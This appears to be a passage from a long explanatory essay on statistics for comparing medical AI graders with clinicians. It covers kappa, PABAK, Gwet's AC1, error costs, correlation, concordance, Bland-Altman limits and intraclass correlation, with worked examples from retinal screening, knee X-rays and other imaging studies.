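A doctor with one patient wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis. For this, de Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement, which they calculate separately for each answer:

agreement on positives = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of cases that both graders call positive, and b and c are the numbers that only one grader or only the other calls positive. For negatives, the number that both call negative replaces a. When the rheumatologists knew the order of the X-rays, specific agreement was 89.2% for progression and 55.6% for no progression. If one of them reported no progression, the other would have agreed only slightly more than half the time. Unlike the FDA's positive percent agreement, specific agreement does not treat either grader as the reference.

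Specific agreement also varies with prevalence. If the retinal algorithm's sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, agreement on positives would fall from 95% at a prevalence of 50% to 34% at 2%, almost as steeply as kappa. De Vet and colleagues accept this because the result is still a probability that a clinician can interpret.

They also concede that some tasks call for a relative measure. A screening programme has to pick out a few diseased people from a large population, and the developers of a new grading scale need to know whether graders can tell its categories apart. Vach and Gerke (2023) go further in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, arguing that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems and that any reasonable measure must take prevalence into account. Agreement on 80% of cases is respectable if two graders each call half of the cases positive, but it is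 the lowest possible if each calls 90% positive.

A relative measure like kappa is also useful in epidemiology, where random grading errors weaken the apparent link between a disease and its causes. Thompson and Walter (1988) concluded in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* that, under certain conditions, kappa indicates how much these errors distort the odds ratio, a standard measure of that link.

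Kappa's dependence on prevalence is appropriate when measuring how well a grader separates the patients in a particular population, but it misleads readers who take kappa to be a fixed property of the grader.

### Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial"

The Landis and Koch bands encourage that mistake. The original labels are "poor" for kappas at or below zero, "slight" for values up to 0.20, "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

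The retinal algorithm could receive any of the five labels for positive kappa, even with unchanged sensitivity and specificity. Its agreement would be almost perfect at a prevalence of 50%, substantial at 11.6%, moderate at 5%, fair at 2% and slight at 1%. Whether a study meets a pass mark of "substantial agreement" therefore depends partly on which patients it includes.

Other scales have the same weakness. Fleiss and colleagues called values below 0.40 "poor" and those from 0.40 to 0.74 "fair to good". Erdmann and colleagues describe a test whose positive results are right 80% of the time and whose negative results are right 95% of the time. At a prevalence of 10%, its kappa is 0.39, which is "poor". A test whose positive results are right only 70% of the time has a kappa of 0.48 at a prevalence of 25%, which is "fair to good".

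### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Dissatisfaction with kappa has led researchers to alternatives that keep its formula but calculate pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, differently. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It assumes that graders acting by chance would use all k categories equally often, so pₑ is 1/k. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, gives the general formula:

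PABAK = (k × pₒ − 1) / (k − 1)

With two categories, this is 2pₒ − 1. For the table of 10,000 images with 2% prevalence, it is 2 × 0.924 − 1 = 0.85, compared with a kappa of 0.32.

Erdmann and colleagues consider this baseline clearer than kappa's, because it represents grades that carry no information. But PABAK only rescales percent agreement, so anyone can calculate it from the agreement and the number of categories, without the rest of the table. It also rises with the number of categories on the form, even if graders never use the extra ones. Agreement of 90% gives a PABAK of 0.80 with two categories and 0.875 with five.

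The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on a different idea of chance. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he objects that kappa treats every grade as a possible guess. He assumes that graders know the correct category for some cases and flip a fair coin for the rest. Two graders can then agree by chance only if at least one of them flips a coin, and in those cases they agree half the time.

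Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet estimates it from the average share of positive grades, π. His estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when half of the grades are positive and close to 0 when nearly all fall in one category. Half of this is the chance agreement:

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

In the table of 10,000 images, the reference standard has 200 positives and the algorithm has 946, so π, the average proportion of positives, is 1,146 / 20,000 = 0.057. AC1's formula implies that at least one grader guessed on 21.6% of the images and that half of these, or 10.8% of all images, were chance agreements. Chance agreement was 88.9% under kappa's formula. AC1 is therefore (0.924 − 0.108) / (1 − 0.108) = 0.92.

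To test AC1, Gwet simulated graders who each guessed 5% of the time at a prevalence of 95%. Kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites later simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined the "true" reliability using AC1's own assumptions, so AC1 was bound to come closest to it. They also point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent graders with the same frequencies would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. For a given percent agreement, AC1 rises as a condition becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls. In their example, two graders each call 90% of cases positive and agree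 on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

The weakest step in Gwet's argument is the estimate of guessing. The formula assumes the most guessing when half of the patients are ill, although such a sample gives no reason to think that the graders were guessing. AC1 also depends on prevalence. Its chance term is calculated from π, the average of the graders' category frequencies, although Yamoah and colleagues describe the term as independent of those frequencies. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that searched company filings for loan conditions. Changing which documents were counted moved the prevalence closer to one half, and kappa rose while AC1 fell in all six pairs of systems.

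The table illustrates the practical problem by comparing the retinal algorithm at 2% prevalence and Yamoah and colleagues' language model with programs that always give the most common answer. At 2% prevalence, such a program never reports disease.

| Grader | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retinal algorithm | 92.4% | 0.316 | 0.848 | 0.915 |
| Always "below moderate" | 98.0% | 0 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
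| Language model | 86.4% | 0.045 | 0.728 | 0.843 |
| Always "exclude" | 99.6% | 0 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

PABAK and AC1 are both higher for the programs that find nothing. The Landis and Koch bands, which *RupeeBias* applies to PABAK, would label these values "almost perfect". Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) applied the bands to AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. For the same diagnoses of a personality disorder, one pair of raters had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke reject this use of the labels, as does the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

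Kappa ranks the four programs more sensibly, but the language model's kappa of 0.045 makes it look almost worthless. The model reduced the number of abstracts a person would need to read from 8,277 to about 1,150 and missed three of the 34 relevant ones. A reviewer might gladly accept that, even though only 2.7% of the abstracts it selected were relevant. When a trustworthy reference standard exists, Erdmann and colleagues advise researchers to estimate sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa. Researchers then also don't need to decide what graders would do by chance.

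## Can two graders with the same kappa make different errors?

Two graders can have the same kappa and make nearly opposite errors. In the retinal study, Krause and colleagues found that one of the three ophthalmologists had the same quadratic kappa as the algorithm, 0.84. They also give each grader's sensitivity and specificity for moderate or worse disease.

| Grader | Quadratic kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
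|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ophthalmologist A | 0.84 | 75.2% | 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 0.80 | 74.9% | 97.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 0.82 | 76.4% | 97.5% |
| Majority of the three | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Algorithm | 0.84 | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Ophthalmologist A missed about 52 of the 210 diseased images and wrongly flagged about 14 of the others, while the algorithm missed six and wrongly flagged 123.

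### Higher kappa, more missed disease

Quadratic kappa covers all five grades, while sensitivity and specificity here describe a single cut-off, so some mismatch is expected. But even when kappa is calculated at that cut-off, it can be higher for the grader who misses more disease.

| Moderate or worse disease | Ophthalmologists' majority | Algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases found | 176 of 210 | 204 of 210 |
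| Cases missed | 34 | 6 |
| False referrals | 31 | 123 |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.72 |

A screening programme that chose the grader with the higher kappa would use the ophthalmologists instead of the algorithm. It would miss 28 more cases but make 92 fewer false referrals, about 3.3 fewer for each extra case missed.

The gap is wider for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, which the same graders also looked for. The algorithm missed four of 79 cases and made 97 false referrals, which gives a kappa of 0.57. The ophthalmologists' majority decision missed 13 of 78 and made 17 false referrals, for a kappa of 0.80. The algorithm made about nine more false referrals for each extra case it caught, so the argument for using it is weaker here.

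A hypothetical grader that missed 82 of the 210 cases in the same 1,813 images and made only six false referrals would have a kappa of 0.72, the same as the algorithm's. It would miss 76 more cases than the algorithm but make 117 fewer false referrals, so a missed case lowers kappa about as much as one and a half false referrals.

That exchange rate comes from the chance correction. The invented grader flags few images, so by chance it would disagree with the specialists on only 313 images, compared with 461 for the algorithm. Each of its errors is therefore a larger share of the disagreement expected by chance. The rate depends on how often each grader reports disease, not on what happens to a patient whose disease is missed.

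### Grading too high and grading too low

The five-grade tables show the direction of the errors. This one counts how often each grader went below or above the specialists' grade.

| Reference grade | Algorithm: too low | Correct | Too high | Ophthalmologists: too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1,356 | 122 | – | 1,432 | 43 |
| Mild | 7 | 43 | 75 | 67 | 38 | 20 |
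| Moderate | 6 | 98 | 40 | 34 | 94 | 16 |
| Severe | 2 | 47 | 1 | 9 | 41 | 0 |
| Proliferative | 4 | 12 | – | 3 | 13 | – |

The ophthalmologists graded mild disease about as badly as the algorithm did, but they usually graded it too low, whereas the algorithm usually graded it too high. When the algorithm was wrong by two grades or more, it graded too high in 53 of 56 cases, compared with 14 of 35 for the ophthalmologists.

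Linear and quadratic weights penalise calling a healthy eye "moderate" as much as calling a moderate eye healthy. In a screening programme, the first error leads to an unnecessary appointment and the second sends a patient home with untreated disease. The algorithm called a healthy eye moderate 44 times and a moderate eye healthy three times. The ophthalmologists' majority made these errors ten and 20 times, respectively.

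The algorithm's pattern reflects its cautious thresholds. For the ophthalmologists, a retina specialist reviewed each disagreement and most often blamed a missed microaneurysm, which led to too low a grade in 63 of 69 cases. Dust and lens marks that resembled lesions were the next most common cause and usually led to too high a grade. Krause and colleagues suggest having the algorithm screen first and people check the images it flags. This would remove many false referrals, but reviewers who miss as much as these ophthalmologists did might also dismiss some real cases.

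Grading too high can be as harmful as grading too low. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a program on 150 slides of prostate biopsies. It found cancer on all 109 malignant slides but graded 57 of them correctly, and its wrong grades were more often too high than too low. Doctors use the grade to choose treatment, so a patient whose cancer is graded too high may have surgery or radiotherapy without needing it.

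The misdiagnosis direction index is one way to report the direction of errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) defines it as false positives minus false negatives, divided by the number of people tested. At the referral cut-off, the index is +0.065 for the algorithm and −0.002 for the ophthalmologists' majority. A test with no errors scores zero, but so does a test with many errors if false positives and false negatives are equal in number, so the index is useful only alongside the number of errors.

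### Putting a cost on each error

Choosing between the two graders requires judging how many false referrals are as bad as one missed case. With that number, we can add up the harm from each grader's errors. The table gives each total as an equivalent number of false referrals.

| One missed case is as bad as | Ophthalmologists' majority | Algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 false referral | 65 | 129 |
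| 3 false referrals | 133 | 141 |
| 5 false referrals | 201 | 153 |
| 9 false referrals | 337 | 177 |

The ophthalmologists do less harm than the algorithm unless a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false referral. For macular oedema, the threshold is about nine times.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend a related measure called net benefit:

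net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a probability of 10% accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive, so each false positive counts as a loss of one ninth of a true positive. At that threshold, the net benefit per 1,000 images is 105 for the algorithm, 95 for the ophthalmologists' majority and 18 for referring everyone.

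Van Calster and colleagues include kappa among the measures that ignore how much worse one kind of error is than another, and show how such measures can mislead. They examined a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 23% more had cancer than the model predicted. Correcting the probabilities raised sensitivity but worsened nearly all the summary measures of classification, the group that includes kappa. The correction moved more women above the 10% threshold for extensive surgery, and those measures ignored that doctors accept extra operations to avoid missing a cancer.

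Kappa can reflect that one type of error matters more than the other if researchers weight them unequally. *Disease identification based on ambulatory drugs dispensation and in-hospital ICD-10 diagnoses* used a kappa weighted by the importance of false negatives relative to false positives. If a missed case counts five times as much as a false referral, kappa is 0.87 for the algorithm and 0.82 for the ophthalmologists' majority, which reverses their order. Weighted kappa still depends on prevalence, so the counts of each error are easier to apply elsewhere.

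Deciding what a missed case is worth is harder than the arithmetic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, estimated that value for retinopathy screening in China. They varied one AI model's threshold to produce 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and simulated 30 years of annual screening for 251,535 people with diabetes. The table adds the kappa each setting would have at the study's prevalence of 7.4%.

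| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest saving | 88.2% | 90.3% | 0.52 |
| Highest specificity | 69.8% | 92.6% | 0.49 |
| Most accurate | 93.3% | 87.7% | 0.48 |
| Most cost-effective | 96.3% | 80.4% | 0.36 |

The most cost-effective setting has the lowest kappa of the four. Compared with the most accurate setting, it would cost $14.8 million more and gain 839 years of healthy life across the whole group. The setting with the highest specificity has almost the same kappa as the most accurate one, but it would miss 30% of cases instead of 7%. It was not among the 14 settings the researchers considered worthwhile.

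These results depend on what a health system is willing to pay. Wang and colleagues assumed it would pay about $31,000 for a year of healthy life, and the preferred setting was best in only 55% of their simulations. The best balance of sensitivity and specificity also differed between rural areas (94.7% and 85.6%) and cities (96.9% and 77.5%). *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of 18 cost-effectiveness studies, concludes that the assumptions have to reflect the local health system.

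Official minimum standards balance sensitivity and specificity differently. According to Wang and colleagues, the FDA required 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity of the first AI device it authorised for retinopathy, while earlier British and Australian recommendations set minimums of 95% for specificity but only 80% or 60% for sensitivity. Based on the retinal study's figures, the algorithm would meet the American standard but fail the British and Australian ones on specificity. The ophthalmologists' majority decision would meet the British and Australian standards but narrowly fail the American one on sensitivity.

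### Weak results behind a good overall kappa

A single kappa can also hide a program's poor performance on one grade, at one hospital or in one group of patients. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Its quadratic kappa on 1,239 test images was 0.88, a value usually labelled "almost perfect". The paper also gives results for each grade.

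| Reference grade | Images | Share the program graded correctly | Share of the program's grades that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 488 | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| 1 | 224 | 61.6% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 327 | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 163 | 89.6% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 37 | 89.2% | 94.4% |

When the program reported grade 1, it was wrong about six times in ten. It also misgraded 41% of the knees with grade 2, the level at which the researchers consider arthritis clinically significant. The results by grade imply an overall accuracy of 72.5%, while the paper reports 70.3%, but a discrepancy of that size would not make the program's grade 1 readings reliable.

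Quadratic kappa stayed high because 97% of the program's errors were off by only one grade, which carries the smallest penalty. The same program, without further training, graded 345 X-rays from a Chinese hospital. It gave the correct grade less often (66.1%) and its average error grew, yet kappa rose to 0.91. Severe arthritis was much more common among these patients, and a wider spread of grades tends to raise kappa.

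A large number of easy cases can have a similar effect. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports quadratic kappas of 0.79 to 0.92 across regions when the samples included healthy tissue, and 0.52 to 0.81 among cancerous samples alone. Part of the drop is expected, because cancers differ less from one another than from healthy tissue. But the lower figures are the relevant ones for a pathologist who already knows a sample contains cancer and needs to grade it.

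Results can also vary by place. Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, tested a commercial program on 20,489 eyes at 20 sites in India, where field workers photographed people at home with handheld cameras. Overall kappa for referable disease was 0.47. The program recognised all 12 eyes with referable disease at one site, but only 24 of 92 at another. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals for the proportion recognised were 74% to 100% and 17% to 36%. Some patients whose disease the program did not recognise would still have been referred to a hospital, because it also refers patients whose photographs it cannot grade.

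A kappa from one collection of images gives little information about such differences. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a retinopathy grader whose kappa was 0.87 on test images from the same collection as its training images. On a second collection, kappa fell to 0.46. Specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but sensitivity for referable disease fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. The grader now missed most referable disease, which a count of false referrals would not have revealed. Choosing new thresholds using the correct grades raised kappa to just 0.58, so the thresholds were only part of the problem.

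## What does a correlation between AI and clinician scores show?

Many programs produce a score on a long scale instead of one of a few grades. To compare such scores with clinicians' scores, researchers often report Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a straight line that slopes upwards, 0 when they show no straight-line trend and −1 when they lie exactly on a line that slopes downwards. The formula is

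r = covariance / (SD₁ × SD₂)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, which measure their spread. For each patient, the difference from the average score in one set is multiplied by the difference from the average in the other, and the covariance is the average of these products. The covariance is positive when patients who score above average with one grader tend to do so with the other.

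The correlation coefficient, r, is 1 whenever the AI and clinician scores fall on a straight, upward-sloping line, even if the two scores are never equal. Suppose clinicians score three patients 10, 20 and 30. An AI that scores every patient ten points higher gives 20, 30 and 40, and one that doubles every score gives 20, 40 and 60. Both have an r of 1 with the clinicians' scores. If treatment starts at 30 points, clinicians would treat one patient based on their own scores and two based on either AI's scores.

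Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the patients' scores. Researchers replace each score with its rank, give tied patients the average of their ranks, and calculate Pearson's r on the ranks. Suppose clinicians score three patients 10, 20 and 30, and an AI gives them the squares of those scores, 100, 400 and 900. Spearman's correlation would be 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson's r would be 0.99 because the points don't lie on a straight line.

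### Raising every grade by one step

In the retinal study by Krause and colleagues, the grades can be numbered 0 to 4, which assumes equal steps between them. The specialists' grades then average 0.35 (standard deviation 0.81), and the algorithm's average 0.50 (standard deviation 0.96). The covariance is 0.670, so the correlation, r, is 0.670 / (0.81 × 0.96) = 0.86.

Suppose a software fault raised all of the algorithm's grades by one step, so that "none" became "mild" and "proliferative" became a new grade 5. The algorithm's average grade would also rise by one, so each grade would be as far from the average as before, and r would still be 0.86. But the algorithm would match the specialists on only 16 of the 1,813 images instead of 1,556. At the "moderate or worse" cut-off, its false referrals would rise from 123 to 240.

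The concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, does register the fault. Its formula includes the difference between the two averages:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the real grades, concordance is 2 × 0.670 / (0.656 + 0.921 + 0.153²) = 0.84. Raising every grade by one step increases the difference in averages from 0.153 to 1.153 and lowers concordance to 0.46. The table also shows the effect of doubling every grade.

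| | Real grades | AI grades raised by one | AI grades doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact matches (of 1,813) | 1,556 | 16 | 1,359 |
| Pearson's r | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Concordance | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

### Why concordance equals quadratic kappa

The concordance of 0.84 is also the algorithm's quadratic kappa, since the two measures are equal for any table of numbered grades. *Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (Sahu, Mathew and Bhaumik, 2025) gives Lin's concordance coefficient in the same form as quadratic kappa: 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between grades to the average expected if the two graders were independent.

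The formula with the covariance follows in two steps. The average squared difference between two sets of scores always equals

variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)² − 2 × covariance

If the graders were independent, the covariance would be zero and the last term would disappear. Subtracting the ratio of the two averages from 1 therefore gives a fraction with twice the covariance in the numerator and the other three terms in the denominator.

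A positive r is never lower than quadratic kappa for the same grades, because differences in average or spread between the AI's and the clinician's grades lower kappa but not r. The retinal algorithm has an r of 0.86 and a quadratic kappa of 0.84, so if one paper reports the first value and another paper reports the second, the two programs may be equally good.

Concordance also penalises small offsets very little. Nearly all of the algorithm's disagreements with the specialists were in the same direction, but its average grade was only 0.15 higher than theirs. The square of that difference makes up 1.5% of the formula's denominator, so neither r nor quadratic kappa would show how one-sided the errors were.

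### A wider range of patients raises correlation

Correlation, like kappa, is a relative measure, so the same errors produce a higher r when the patients differ more in severity. In this invented example, an AI and clinicians score two groups of eight patients from 0 to 100. The AI makes the same errors in both groups, but severity varies widely in one group and hardly at all in the other.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
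|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Varied group: clinicians | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Varied group: AI | 14 | 29 | 32 | 45 | 54 | 67 | 75 | 84 |
| Similar group: clinicians | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 |
| Similar group: AI | 45 | 51 | 45 | 49 | 49 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| AI minus clinicians (both groups) | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's r is 0.996 in the varied group and 0.73 in the similar group. Researchers who recruit people ranging from healthy volunteers to intensive care patients can therefore expect a high r even from a mediocre program.

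Larger errors can also lower r in part of a sample, even when the range of grades is no narrower. Without the healthy eyes, r for the retinal algorithm falls from 0.86 to 0.71 because the algorithm made larger errors on diseased eyes. The specialists' grades are about as spread out as before (a standard deviation of 0.83 instead of 0.81).

The range effect also explains why a program with a high r across patients may still track one patient poorly over time. Suppose patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the AI's error has a standard deviation of 4 points at each visit. Across patients, r between the AI's scores and the true scores is 0.98. Now suppose patients' true scores change between two visits with a standard deviation of only 3 points. The AI's estimate of each change includes the errors from both visits, which have a combined standard deviation of 5.7 points,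 so the correlation between estimated and true change is 0.47. An error that stays the same at every visit does not affect the estimated change, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

*Automated RANO 2.0-Aligned Response Assessment for Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* (Siakallis and Bisdas, 2026) tested a program that measures brain tumours on repeated scans for treatment trials. Its measurements of tumour size and change in size correlated moderately to strongly with an expert's, but individual measurements often differed substantially. The program and the expert agreed less well on whether a tumour was shrinking, stable or growing. The program classed a tumour as growing if the product of its two diameters had increased by at least 25%, so a modest measuring error could move a patient into a different category.

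### Measuring the differences directly

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argue that doctors need to know how far a new method is likely to differ from the old one in a single patient. Their method works with the differences themselves:

1. Subtract the clinicians' score from the AI's score for each patient.
2. Calculate the mean difference, which shows whether the AI tends to score higher or lower.
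3. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences.
4. Add 1.96 standard deviations to the mean difference and subtract the same amount from it. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between these limits of agreement.

In the invented example, the mean difference is 5 points and the standard deviation is 2.14. The limits are therefore 5 ± 4.2, or 0.8 to 9.2 points, in both groups of patients.

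Whether these limits are acceptable is a clinical question, and Bland and Altman advise researchers to decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate. If a difference of 10 points would not change anyone's treatment, the AI's scores look close enough. If doctors can accept a difference of at most 5 points, the scores do not look close enough, but subtracting 5 from every AI score would move the limits to −4.2 and 4.2, which would be acceptable.

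The limits are estimates and can be very imprecise in a small study. With eight patients, the 95% confidence interval for the upper limit runs from about 6 to 12 points, so the true upper limit might exceed a tolerance of 10 points.

In Bland and Altman's example, two meters measured how fast 17 people could breathe out. The correlation (r) was 0.94 and the mean difference was only about 2 litres per minute. But the limits of agreement showed that the smaller meter could read 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. Among people with readings below 500 litres per minute, r was 0.88, and among those with higher readings, 0.90. Both are lower than the overall r, although agreement cannot be worse in each half of the sample than in the whole.

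They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, because a single pair of limits is misleading if errors grow with severity. When the differences are proportional to the scores, researchers can take logarithms first and express the limits as percentages. In one heart measurement, this gave limits of 20% below to 27% above. Errors in the clinicians' scores also widen the limits and lower the correlation.

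The method suits continuous scores better than scales with only a few grades. For the retinal algorithm, the limits are −0.80 and +1.11 grades. Differences are always whole grades, so only exact matches and scores one grade too high fall within the limits. Together, these account for 96% of the images. The confusion matrix gives the same information in more detail and shows which errors cross the referral cut-off.

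### Intraclass correlation

Validation studies often report reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It has several forms, and the choice between two of them determines whether a constant offset counts as error:

absolute-agreement ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + grader variance + remaining error)

consistency ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + remaining error)

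Grader variance is the variation between the graders' average scores. If an AI scores every patient exactly ten points higher than clinicians do, its consistency ICC is 1 and its absolute-agreement ICC is below 1. The table gives both forms for the invented example.

| | Varied group | Similar group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean difference | 5 points | 5 points |
| Limits of agreement | 0.8 to 9.2 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
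| Pearson's r | 0.996 | 0.73 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Concordance | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The absolute-agreement ICC is close to concordance and has the same weakness. In the varied group, an AI that scores patients 5 points too high on average still has an ICC of 0.98, because 5 points is small compared with the differences between patients.

The consistency form is reasonable when a constant offset between raters does not matter. *How to assess communication skills?*, in which two raters scored 135 videos, used it because it is less affected by one rater being stricter than the other. The absolute-agreement form is better for an AI whose score decides who is treated, because an offset could change that decision.

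An ICC can also describe one grader or the average of several, and averages are much more reliable. Kourukmas, Roth and Geerling (2022), in *Automated vs. human evaluation of corneal staining*, asked 22 graders, most of them eye doctors, to grade damage to the surface of the eye from 0 to 5. The ICC was 0.994, although Fleiss' kappa in the first round was only 0.46 and a few grades were three or four steps from the most common one. Kourukmas and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that kappa treats small and large disagreements the same. Averaging may also contribute. If 0.994 is the ICC for the average of all 22 graders, the ICC for a single grader is about 0.88.

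### Studies in which correlation and bias differ

In one chest X-ray competition, AI scores had a high coefficient and a small mean difference from radiologists' scores, but large individual errors. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes how nine algorithms scored the severity of COVID-19 on 814 X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 24. The reference was the median of three radiologists' readings. The median of the nine algorithms' scores for each X-ray had a quadratic kappa of 0.879 against this reference, so Pearson's r must have been at least as high.

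The mean difference from the reference was only 0.4 points, but the limits of agreement were about 6 points either way, a quarter of the scale. Six points is the score for dense shadowing over 25% to 50% of one lung. The algorithms also tended to score the most severe cases too low. This had little effect on the mean difference because most patients had milder disease. About a quarter of the X-rays had a reference score of zero, and without them the winning algorithm's kappa fell from 0.885 to 0.851.

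*Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* reports a similar pattern for another program. The program's scores had an r of 0.93 against the consensus of four readers, but its average error grew from about 1.7 points in the mildest group of patients to 3.9 in the most severe. The paper describes this increase as proportionate to the higher scores, which is fair, but a doctor who uses a fixed threshold to choose treatment would still find the program least precise for the sickest patients.

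A study of heart scans found a modest correlation between AI and expert measurements, with little bias. *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis for global longitudinal strain monitoring* (Saijo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 92 women whose breast cancer treatment could damage the heart. An AI and two experts measured strain, the percentage by which the heart muscle shortens with each beat, on 456 ultrasound scans. The AI's average was 17.7% and the experts' 18.4%. Pearson's r was 0.64 and the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.63, below the researchers' target of 0.70.

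The two coefficients are almost equal, so correcting the offset would barely raise the ICC. Most of the disagreement came from scatter in both directions, with limits of agreement of −3.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The correlation may be low partly because the women's hearts were mostly healthy and varied little.

Doctors suspect heart damage when strain falls by more than 15% of its starting value, or about 2.8 points for an average patient. A steady offset between the AI's and the experts' measurements largely cancels out of that calculation, and their average trends over time did not differ detectably. The AI flagged 32 of the 92 women and the experts flagged 29. But the AI missed five of the experts' cases and flagged eight women the experts did not, so they disagreed about 13 women. Similar averages and totals therefore do not show that the AI tracked each woman's heart as the experts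 did.

A steady offset can also come from how researchers put the scores on a common scale. *Evaluating Equity in AI-Supported Functional Assessment* (2026) compared therapists' ratings of movement after a stroke with scores an AI system calculated from body sensors and a depth camera. According to the essay *On Agreeing with AI*, 90 patients took part and the absolute-agreement ICCs ranged from 0.68 for leg symmetry to 0.79 for speed. The AI's average score was 1.8 to 2.9 points higher than the therapists' for every aspect of movement, apparently on a 100-point scale.

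This offset barely affects the ICCs, even though the absolute-agreement form counts it as error. The scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so removing an offset of 2.9 points would raise an ICC by less than 0.03.

The offset is hard to interpret because a sensor measures walking speed in metres per second, while a therapist gives a rating. To subtract one from the other, the researchers rescaled each AI measure so that its lowest and highest values matched the ends of the therapists' scale. One unusually slow patient could therefore change everyone else's score. The essay points out that another method of rescaling would have produced different offsets and ICCs. Matching the two averages, for example, would have made the offset zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that the AI judged patients too generously.

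### When correlation is the right tool

Correlation is useful when two scores have different units, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The program that Kourukmas and colleagues tested counts stained spots on the eye, while doctors assign a grade from 0 to 5. Across 30 images, the Spearman correlation between the spot count and the doctors' most common grade for each image was 0.91. The program therefore ranked the images by severity in nearly the same order as the doctors, but the correlation does not show how many spots correspond to a given grade.

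Correlation also suits programs meant to rank patients, such as those that set the order in which a radiologist reads scans. That order would be the same even if every score were ten points too high. The protocol *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* specifies Spearman's correlation for comparing two models' rankings of patients with the order that clinicians choose.

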